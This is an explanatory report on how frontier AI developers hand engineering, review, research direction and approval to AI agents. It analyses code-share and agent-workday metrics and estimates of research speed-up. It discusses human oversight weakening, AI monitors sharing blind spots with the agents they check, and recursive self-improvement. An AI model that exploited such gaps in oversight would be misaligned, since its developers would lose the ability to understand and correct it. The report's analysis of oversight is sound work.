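# Who directs frontier AI development when AI systems help build the next models

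## How a frontier model is built and which decisions steer it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Few companies train them, and the best known of these frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building such a model into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

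Until about 2023, people did nearly all of both. They then began to paste short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors, and since 2025 they have given whole tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step work with limited human input between steps. For example, it can edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again before anyone looks. How far people still direct the process depends on which parts of it they have given to agents.

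### From an idea to a released model

The work starts with ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples, such as how a model might behave on a new test, whether a certain technique would improve performance, or what causes an odd behaviour. Computing power is limited, so someone also has to rank the ideas. Agents can suggest experiments, and in one early study AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Agents seem to do little of the larger planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of task and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But that measure counts text, and plans are much shorter than code, so planning would be a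 small share of the output even if an agent chose every experiment.

OpenAI says that before an idea reaches a product, researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

A language model learns from an enormous body of text and code, and the team next decides what to include and in what proportions. AI now does much of the sorting. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers from frontier developers and elsewhere, describes models that judge other models' output or filter training data "at massive scale". Models also write some of the training material.

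In pretraining, the model works through this material and learns to predict it, piece by piece. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the process as one simple optimisation step repeated many times on a vast amount of computing power. Pachocki also describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who ordered them. Whoever approves an expensive run therefore has to rely on a forecast of what it will produce. Agents now help to monitor training, diagnose failures and make the code faster. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the machines and a short description of the problem. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to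 three days.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training trains it to follow instructions and finish tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward for a good attempt, and becomes more likely to act that way again. Pachocki writes that when the aim is good behaviour, AI usually grades the attempts against a written "spec" or "constitution" that sets out how the model should act. AI also creates many of the tasks. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, an employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built by hand.

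Evaluation tests what the model can do, including the harm it could cause, and how it behaves. Agents generate test data and environments for it, and they summarise, filter and analyse the findings. The people who decide what to do with the model may therefore read an account of it that another model prepared.

The company then starts using the model in its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment often comes before public release, and the safeguards and permissions may differ from those that customers get. This stage is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens, but it is when a new model can start work on its successor by writing the training code, filtering the data and grading the answers. Anthropic counted roughly 30,000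 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

Release, or external deployment, makes the model available to the public or to selected customers. Agents help keep the service running. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

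In practice, these stages overlap. Evaluation can begin before training ends, and OpenAI now requires evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned (roughly, that the model tries to do what its developers intend). A company may also use an early version internally while it continues work on the final one.

### Four functions and the word "handoff"

A list of what agents do at each stage doesn't show who is in charge. An agent that writes a data filter on instruction and one that decides the data needs filtering are both "working on data", but the difference between them is very important.

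Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and the systems that monitor them, offers a way to keep such cases apart. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the organisation's November report, divide AI research and development into execution, review and decision-making. They then split decision-making in two, which gives four functions:

- **Doing the work:** writing research code, generating and filtering data, supplying the reward signal in post-training.
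- **Reviewing it:** checking the quality of plans and results, and watching the activity of agents for harmful or unwanted behaviour.
- **Setting direction:** deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run.
- **Authorising consequential steps:** approving decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large pretraining run, an internal or external deployment, or a weakening of the oversight of agents.

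They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all these functions to internally deployed agents. They define it as complete when agents have both the capability and the authority to carry out every function with no human involvement. Agents can have one without the other. A company might have agents that could competently approve a training run and still insist that a person do it, while a company in a hurry might let agents approve things they judge badly. "Automation of AI research" is a broader term for any use of AI to do part of the work, regardless of who holds authority.

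Direction-setting has the least clear boundaries of the four. Anthropic describes how its staff progress: a junior employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. All of these jobs involve choices. Someone who asks an agent to find out why the network is slow sets the goal but leaves the agent to choose the method, which includes many small decisions about what to examine and what to ignore. Authorisation is easier to locate because it applies to particular events and a named person or committee can hold it.

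Pistillo and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much decision-making companies have handed to AI systems. In their summary, they write that companies increasingly hand off high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions, which they infer from the growing share of work that agents lead. In the body of the report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff and state that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The second account fits the evidence better. An agent can lead a task from start to finish while a person supervises it and approves the result, and leading many tasks in this way is very different from deciding whether to deploy a model.

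### One proposal in three firms

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer is preparing its next model, and someone proposes changing the training data by adding more scientific papers and using a new filter to remove low-quality web pages. The table shows how this proposal would be handled at a firm that uses no AI, one where agents write the code, and one where agents also propose and check changes.

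| Function | No AI help | Agents write the code | Agents also propose and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting direction: who proposes? | A research scientist suspects that the change would improve reasoning and designs a test | A research scientist, in the same way | An agent studies earlier results, proposes the change and designs the test; a person had asked only for "better reasoning" |
| Doing the work: who implements? | Engineers write the filter and train small models on the old and new data | Agents do both, on an engineer's instructions | Agents do both, on another agent's instructions |
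| Reviewing: who checks? | A second engineer reads the code; colleagues look through samples of the data | Engineers read the agents' code and look through samples | Other agents read the code and the samples; people see the cases they flag |
| Authorising: who approves? | The head of research | The head of research | The head of research, on a recommendation that agents wrote |

The bottom row barely changes. In all three firms, a human approves the new data before the expensive run begins, and all three could truthfully tell a regulator that.

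Suppose the filter wrongly treats pages full of numbers as spam and throws out a large amount of good medical text. In the firm without AI, the engineer who wrote the rule may notice the fault while scrolling through the discarded pages, and someone can explain the filter if the head of research asks how it works. In the firm with coding agents, the reviewer has to find the fault in code that no colleague wrote, and probably has more code to read. Where agents also do the checking, people learn of the fault only if an agent flags it, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. The head of research sees a summary that says the small test models did better on reasoning but doesn't mention medicine, because nobody asked about it.

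Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an actor has oversight of a research process only if they understand it and exercise informed control over it. The third head of research still has control, in the sense that a "no" would stop the change, but has less of the understanding that would give them a reason to say no. According to Pistillo and colleagues, research on organisations similarly suggests that people asked to approve options prepared by others tend to ratify what they are given.

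Even so, the most automated firm need not be the most careless, because agents leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. The head of research could ask for a breakdown of the discarded pages by subject and have it within minutes, though whether anyone asks depends on habit and deadlines. Chan and colleagues point out that staff who no longer write code could spend the time on oversight, but that they might equally spend it on making models more capable.

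Today's frontier developers seem to sit between the second firm and the third. Agents write most of the code and do much of the first-pass review. By Anthropic's November 2026 count, they wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. Agents have also designed experiments on their own in at least one published Anthropic project, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people "set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

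### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and develop their own successors without human involvement, so no head of research directs the work and no person asks for improvements such as better reasoning. The companies say this has not happened. "We are not there yet," Anthropic writes, adding that it is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic has also stated, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of Anthropic's research and development that the company has measured.

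OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first of two milestones, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 and says should work under human supervision. It says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

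Companies do not always use the term "recursive self-improvement" so strictly. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it might take place "even while people remain involved", which would cover a firm like the third one in the table. A company can therefore report progress towards it, or even some degree of it, without having removed anyone from the process.

Outsiders have little evidence they can use to test these accounts. The research organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

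## What the share of AI-written code measures

Because so much of the evidence is redacted, outsiders often rely on the share of a company's code that AI writes, a figure that companies publish freely. Companies do not all count the same code when calculating this share. In January 2026, two people describing Anthropic's code gave figures up to 30 percentage points apart.

### The published figures

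The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* collects three figures from Google, all for new code that AI generates and human developers then review. The technology site TechSpot quotes a figure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Anthropic reports the AI-written share of its merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase. Its latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Pistillo and colleagues quote. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) also gives a company-wide range from an Anthropic spokesperson.

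| Company | Date | Share | What the company counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code, AI-generated and then reviewed | The Decoder |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same | The Decoder |
| Google | 2026 | 75% | The same | The Decoder |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects | TechSpot |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
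| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code company-wide, with no counting rule | Nolan |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributable to Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Over 90% | Merged code | Pistillo and colleagues |

Microsoft's figure is the hardest to compare with the others. Taken literally, it covers everything in the repositories, including code written before AI could write any. If a company has 10 million old lines and adds a million new ones, three-quarters of them from AI, then AI accounts for 75% of its new code but only about 7% of its repositories. Nadella also spoke of code "written by software", which could include the output of code generators that predate language models.

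In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code and that he had not written any himself for more than two months. An Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code itself. Because Cherny runs the coding-agent team, he probably sees the part of the company that relies on agents most.

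OpenAI says that 98% of its employees use Codex, its coding agent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by OpenAI economists and outside co-authors (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Neither figure can be converted into a share of code, because the first may include occasional users and the second includes explanations and failed attempts as well as finished programs. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as Roon, has said that AI writes 100% of their code, but that is one person's account of their own work.

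Companies outside the frontier also report these shares. At the financial firm Chime, according to TechSpot, "AI-assisted" development rose from 29% to 84% of shipped code in four months. "Assisted" is broader than "generated", since it could include code an engineer mostly typed with some help from a model.

### How a company arrives at the percentage

A company first has to choose which unit of code to count. Engineers submit code in bundles, called changes or pull requests, which can contain one line or several thousand. Counting changes gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new training system, but counting lines gives more weight to long-winded code.

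The company then needs a rule for attributing code. The software that stores code records who made each change, and it can list an agent. But if an engineer copies an agent's code into an editor and submits it, the record may list only the engineer. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution system, which make its published share lower than the true one.

Human edits complicate this further. If an engineer rewrites a third of an agent's change before merging it, the company could credit the agent with the whole change or only the lines the engineer kept. Google's description, "generated by AI and then reviewed", would fit either choice. Anthropic counts lines it can attribute to Claude, but doesn't explain how it counts a line that Claude wrote and a person then edited.

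The share depends just as much on which code is counted. Agents write a great deal of code that nobody intends to keep, such as a script to rename some files or a quick program to plot a result. Anthropic's executives, including its finance chief, Krishna Rao, have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Anthropic explains that this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% for May 2026 covers only lines merged to production. The production total also includes files that ordinary programs generate automatically, which lower Claude's share even though no person wrote them.

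*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more careful rule for which code to count. It would count code from the sort of work that employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what reaches the company's repositories. It would also count useful extras that nobody would have had time to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing experiment results. It would exclude synthetic training data and code that models produce as practice during reinforcement learning.

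An invented week at one company illustrates the effect of these choices. Agents write 900 of the 1,000 changes merged that week, but only 60,000 of the 100,000 merged lines. They also write 200,000 lines that nobody merges. An ordinary code generator produces 20,000 of the merged lines, and engineers rewrite 10,000 of the agents' lines before merging them.

| What the company counts | Credited to agents | Total | Share |
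|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| All lines, merged or not | 260,000 | 300,000 | 87% |
| Merged lines, without the automatically generated ones | 60,000 | 80,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines, with rewritten lines credited to people | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

Every row accurately describes the same week. The first and fourth rows differ because the average agent change is about 67 lines long, while the average change from everyone else is 400. Perhaps the agents fixed hundreds of small bugs while a few engineers moved a large component. If the company reported merged lines one quarter and all lines the next, its reported AI share would rise from 60% to 87% even if nobody worked differently.

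Merged lines are probably the best basis for judging the code a company relies on day to day. They are less suitable for judging research, because an experiment can determine what goes into the next model even if its code never enters the shared codebase. A count of merged lines may therefore leave out some of the agents' most influential work.

### The forecast of 90%

Much of the argument about code share goes back to March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Amodei did not specify whose code or which code he meant. He also said, in a qualification that has received less attention, that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

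About six months later, The Information published a column concluding that the forecast had not come true. The reporters read the forecast as a claim about all code everywhere and asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from a chatbot's summary of surveys. The column also quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of a data-analysis start-up, who thought 90% was plausible for the visible parts of websites and apps if first drafts counted, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

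Amodei defended the forecast in a conversation with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, calling it "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News reports mostly repeated the first statement.

Redwood Research disagreed with Amodei's forecast even if it applied only to Anthropic, the most charitable reading. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the company. If the count included every useful script, including throwaway ones, it thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Readers can't check these estimates because they rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. But Anthropic later used much the same distinction between merged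 and throwaway code to explain the gap between its own figures.

Redwood Research expected the 90% mark to come nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's published counts put Claude's share of merged code above 80% in May 2026 and above 90% by November. The two statements are worded almost identically, so they probably use the same counting rule. If so, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 20 months after the forecast, at least eight months after the latest date Amodei gave. Because the count leaves out some of Claude's work, the true crossing may have been earlier, perhaps within Redwood Research's range. The forecast has been less accurate for the industry as a whole, since even Google reported 75% in 2026.

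Amodei was right that AI would write a growing share of code, but the date he predicted was too early. Redwood Research objected to the defence of the forecast as much as to the forecast itself, because Amodei had an incentive to suggest that AI was progressing quickly and that the prediction had come true. Google and Microsoft have the same incentive, since they also sell coding tools. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document and explain how it had measured it. Anthropic's May 2026 figure came with a counting rule and mostly meets that request.

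### What a high share reveals

A well-defined share of AI-written code is good evidence of how deeply a company has adopted agents. Merged code has passed whatever checks the company applies, and other people will build on it. Anthropic's rise from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months means that agents went from an occasional aid to the normal way of writing code. Company policy may explain some of the increase. Redwood Research points out that staff may use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it well, or to test the company's own product, but even then the company depends on the code they merge.

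The share also helps show how much code needs checking by someone other than its author. When engineers write code themselves, at least one person has thought about each line, however briefly. In the invented week, nobody had thought about 60,000 of the merged lines when they were written. If 20 engineers divided those lines equally, each would have 3,000 to read, in addition to their colleagues' code. Outsiders can calculate this only if the company publishes the volume of code as well as the percentage. The volume matters at least as much as the share at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

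The share can also indicate dependence on a single model, but only if the company names the model instead of giving one percentage for "AI". Anthropic's figure is for Claude. If Claude tends to handle some kind of error badly, that fault could appear throughout the codebase, and the automated reviewer of proposed changes is also Claude. Google's engineers use the company's Gemini models, although The Decoder notes a Business Insider report that some staff at Google DeepMind may use Claude Code. A company whose code came from several unrelated models would be less exposed to one model's faults and could more easily withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe.

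### What it leaves out

Who wrote a piece of code has little to do with who chose the task. A data filter written by AI counts toward the share whether a scientist asked for it or an agent proposed it, so two companies could both report a share of 90% even if scientists choose most of the tasks at one and agents choose most of them at the other.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to this question by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate for August 2026 was 26%, far below Claude's share of the code. One number measures code and the other measures research and development work, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, it shows that reading a 90% code share as 90% control would be misleading.

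The share also doesn't show whether anyone understood the code. An agent's change has the same recorded authorship whether an engineer studies it for an hour or approves it unread. Anthropic has warned, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". One of its employees described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to".

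The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. A 90% share would mean that each engineer produces ten times as much only if people still wrote as much code as before and every additional line were worth as much as theirs. Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader who commented on the post expected a gain of at least fourfold, arguing that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of what they merge. They disagree about the value of the extra merged code, which the share doesn't measure. METR put the recent pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, a much smaller change than the one in code share.

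### Why the figure stops being useful near 100%

When agents already write most of a company's code, their share can rise only slightly, even if their output grows many times over. Suppose people write 90,000 lines a week and agents write 10,000, a share of 10%. If the agents triple their output and people write as much as before, the share rises to 25%. If people instead write 10,000 lines and agents 90,000, the same tripling raises the share from 90% to about 96%, and another tripling raises it to about 99%. Agents then write 810,000 lines a week, so anyone who has to check their code has nine times as much to check, although the share has risen by only about nine points.

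Small counting errors matter more as the share approaches 100%. If code generators that don't use AI produce 4% of merged lines and the company includes those lines in the total, the AI-written share can't exceed 96%, even if engineers write nothing by hand. A rise from 94% to 95% could come from more work by agents or from a fix to the attribution system.

The last few per cent of code, which people still write, may be very different from the rest. It could be routine settings that nobody has bothered to delegate, or it could be the lines that determine what behaviour a training run rewards. In the second case, people would still have a good deal of influence even if AI systems wrote 99% of the code. A list of the kinds of code that people still write would help more than a more precise figure for the share.

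### Whether agent workdays do better

OpenAI has published a different measure, the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation. An agent workday is eight hours of agent running time. The ratio was below 1 before June 2026 and reached 3.1 by mid-August. Pistillo and colleagues report that it had risen to 5.7 in November.

The ratio has no upper limit, so it avoids the problem that code share has near 100%. It almost doubled in three months, which Anthropic's code share could not have done from 80%. It also covers work that produces no merged code, such as watching a training run or analysing a failed experiment. The ratio is better than code share for tracking how quickly a company is expanding its use of agents.

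The ratio of agent hours to human hours is a poor measure of how much work agents do. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) points out in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that an agent can run for 24 hours while a person works for eight, so one agent that never stops logs three workdays a day. August's ratio of 3.1 is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each person at work, and November's 5.7 to about two. That is still a lot of computer time, but it doesn't show that agents do the work of six people.

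The amount of work agents do in an hour of running time also varies. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than the previous version. If OpenAI's agents sped up by that much and received the same tasks, they could finish in about 23% less time, and the ratio would fall even though the agents had improved. An agent that spends six hours failing at a task adds more to the total than one that solves it in ten minutes. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond, so a company that counted idle time could report a ratio five times as high as one that didn't.

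Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, at the company's public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If the pace held from August to November, that value would have risen about eightfold while running time per person less than doubled. So agents may have used more expensive models or produced more text in each hour, and the ratio would not reflect either change.

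Agent use also varies widely around the average. In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A few very heavy users could therefore raise the ratio without much change in how their colleagues work. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all agent use.

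Large groups of agents could make the ratio of agent to human workdays almost meaningless. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that is 110,000 agent workdays. A research organisation of 2,000 people works 10,000 days in a normal week, so this project would add 11 to its ratio for that week. Pistillo and colleagues use the same project to argue that any proportion between human and AI effort will now be inflated. They consider code share, code volume and agent workdays saturated or close to it. They are right that a further rise in the ratio would reveal little about who is in charge, though "saturated" seems the wrong word for a ratio that can keep rising indefinitely.

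OpenAI's November 2026 report sensibly lists agent use under "inputs", and lines of code and research experiments under "outputs". Success on real tasks is closer to what people want to know. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Agent workdays count an hour of competent monitoring the same as an hour of failed engineering.

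Success rates also have a weakness, because someone or something has to decide what counts as success. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the results and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The company says such measures could be more useful than counts of code but are harder to develop and validate.

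## How far AI-written code speeds up research

Agents that succeed at more tasks should speed up research, but how much depends on everything else that research requires. The pace matters for control because it sets how long people have to examine one model before the next arrives. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a model properly and produces a much more capable one every six months. If progress doubles in speed, testing takes up almost half of the time between models instead of almost a quarter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards.

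The pace of AI progress can also trigger requirements under at least one safety framework, a company's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic crosses one threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Whether AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 or 2 therefore affects what the policy requires.

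### Amdahl's law

If coding becomes eight times as fast, an engineer who also reads results, waits for training runs and sits in meetings speeds up by less than that. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967, and the formula now known as Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster.

Take a project that used to need one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time spent on work that AI accelerates, and s the factor by which AI accelerates it. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part shrinks from p to p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

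S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding took half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, the project needs 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its original time, so the overall speedup, S, is about 1.8. The work AI doesn't accelerate now fills 89% of the project, and even instant coding could only double the overall speed. If coding took 90% of the time, the project needs 0.1 + 0.1125 = 0.2125 of its original time, so S is about 4.7. The work AI doesn't accelerate then fills 47% of the project, and instant coding would make the project ten times as fast.

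Companies publish neither p nor s. The share of code that AI writes isn't a measure of p, because a company where AI writes 90% of the code may employ people who never spent more than a third of their time coding. Growth in code per engineer isn't a measure of s either, because engineers may now spend more or fewer hours coding than before.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the unaccelerated part stays the same length, which may not hold when computing power is scarce. Suppose a team's chips can run ten experiments a week, but the team could previously write code for only eight. If agents now prepare 80 a week, the team can complete only ten, 25% more than before, while the other 70 wait for chips.

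Agents can ease this limit by making experiments run faster. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Gains on large training runs are probably much smaller, because engineers have already heavily tuned the code for those runs.

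The law's second doubtful assumption is that people keep doing the same mix of work. An Anthropic researcher told METR that before AI, some experiments never happened because coding a single idea could take one or two days. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff now try far more such experiments. These extra experiments have some value, but on average probably less than the ones people already thought worth two days of work.

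### Eight times as much code

According to Kwa (2026), merged code per Anthropic engineer was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Engineers much more likely changed what they work on than kept the same mix of work while code output grew eightfold. If they had kept producing code and everything else in the same proportions, code output could have grown only as fast as the whole project. It could never have more than doubled if coding took half of everyone's time before AI, and eightfold growth would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths.

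Kwa, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, calculated what eightfold output implies if the mix can change. The calculation adds a number, σ (sigma), for how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as running another experiment instead of thinking longer about the last one. In the notation above, the researcher's speed-up U is:

U = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

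U = 3 means that AI helps as much as doing everything, including thinking and talking, three times as fast would. When σ is 0, code can't replace anything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches U = s^p. If p is one half, eight times as much code then gives U = √8, or about 2.8.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ, so Kwa tried a range of values. For each value, the table shows how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

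| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate in the last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain so much code, and that speed-up frees hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel when output has grown about 7.4 times, so the estimate's stability at eightfold growth is partly luck.

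The choice of p matters much more. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable when asked. Eight times as much code gives a speed-up of 1.9 times if p is 0.3 and 4.3 times if p is 0.7.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 because AI probably helps most with low-stakes code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which assumes that AI helps only with code. A 1.3-fold gain on the rest of the job would raise the simple estimate from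 2.8 to 3.2.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and fairly mild assumptions lower the number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, a factor of eight falls to about 2.7, and the square root of that is 1.6. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code serves research rather than products.

### What employees report

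In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the fourfold figure as it first appeared in the model's system card, the safety document published with the model. It objects that "productivity" could mean several things. The figure could mean that AI is as useful as having all staff work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many staff. The second would help much less, because a larger team has to coordinate and some steps can't happen in parallel. The figure could also mean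 that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. An engineer who spent the week on a dashboard that would once have taken a month could truthfully report a fourfold gain, even if the dashboard had little value.

Anthropic's later description of the poll refers to projects people would have worked on regardless, which rules out some cases like the dashboard. It still doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of a faster company or a larger one. Redwood Research guessed a factor of about 1.55 for a faster company, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It had low confidence in both figures, which rest on judgement rather than a published measurement.

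People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their effect. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

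Recent controlled trials probably understate how much AI speeds up developers. METR (2026) found that a newer trial was missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users too, so it concluded that its result was likely a lower bound on the speedup. The polls probably overstate the speedup, and the size of either error is unknown.

By October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

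### From faster staff to faster progress

A fourfold increase in researchers' speed makes models improve less than four times as fast, because research also uses computing power. Redwood Research roughly estimates that the speed of research grows as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the speed-up in labour and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same (C = 1), a fourfold labour speed-up makes research about 2.1 times as fast.

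Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in models to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which don't speed up just because staff work faster. With methods improving 2.15 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Reaching twice the original pace would require labour to be about 5.3 times as fast.

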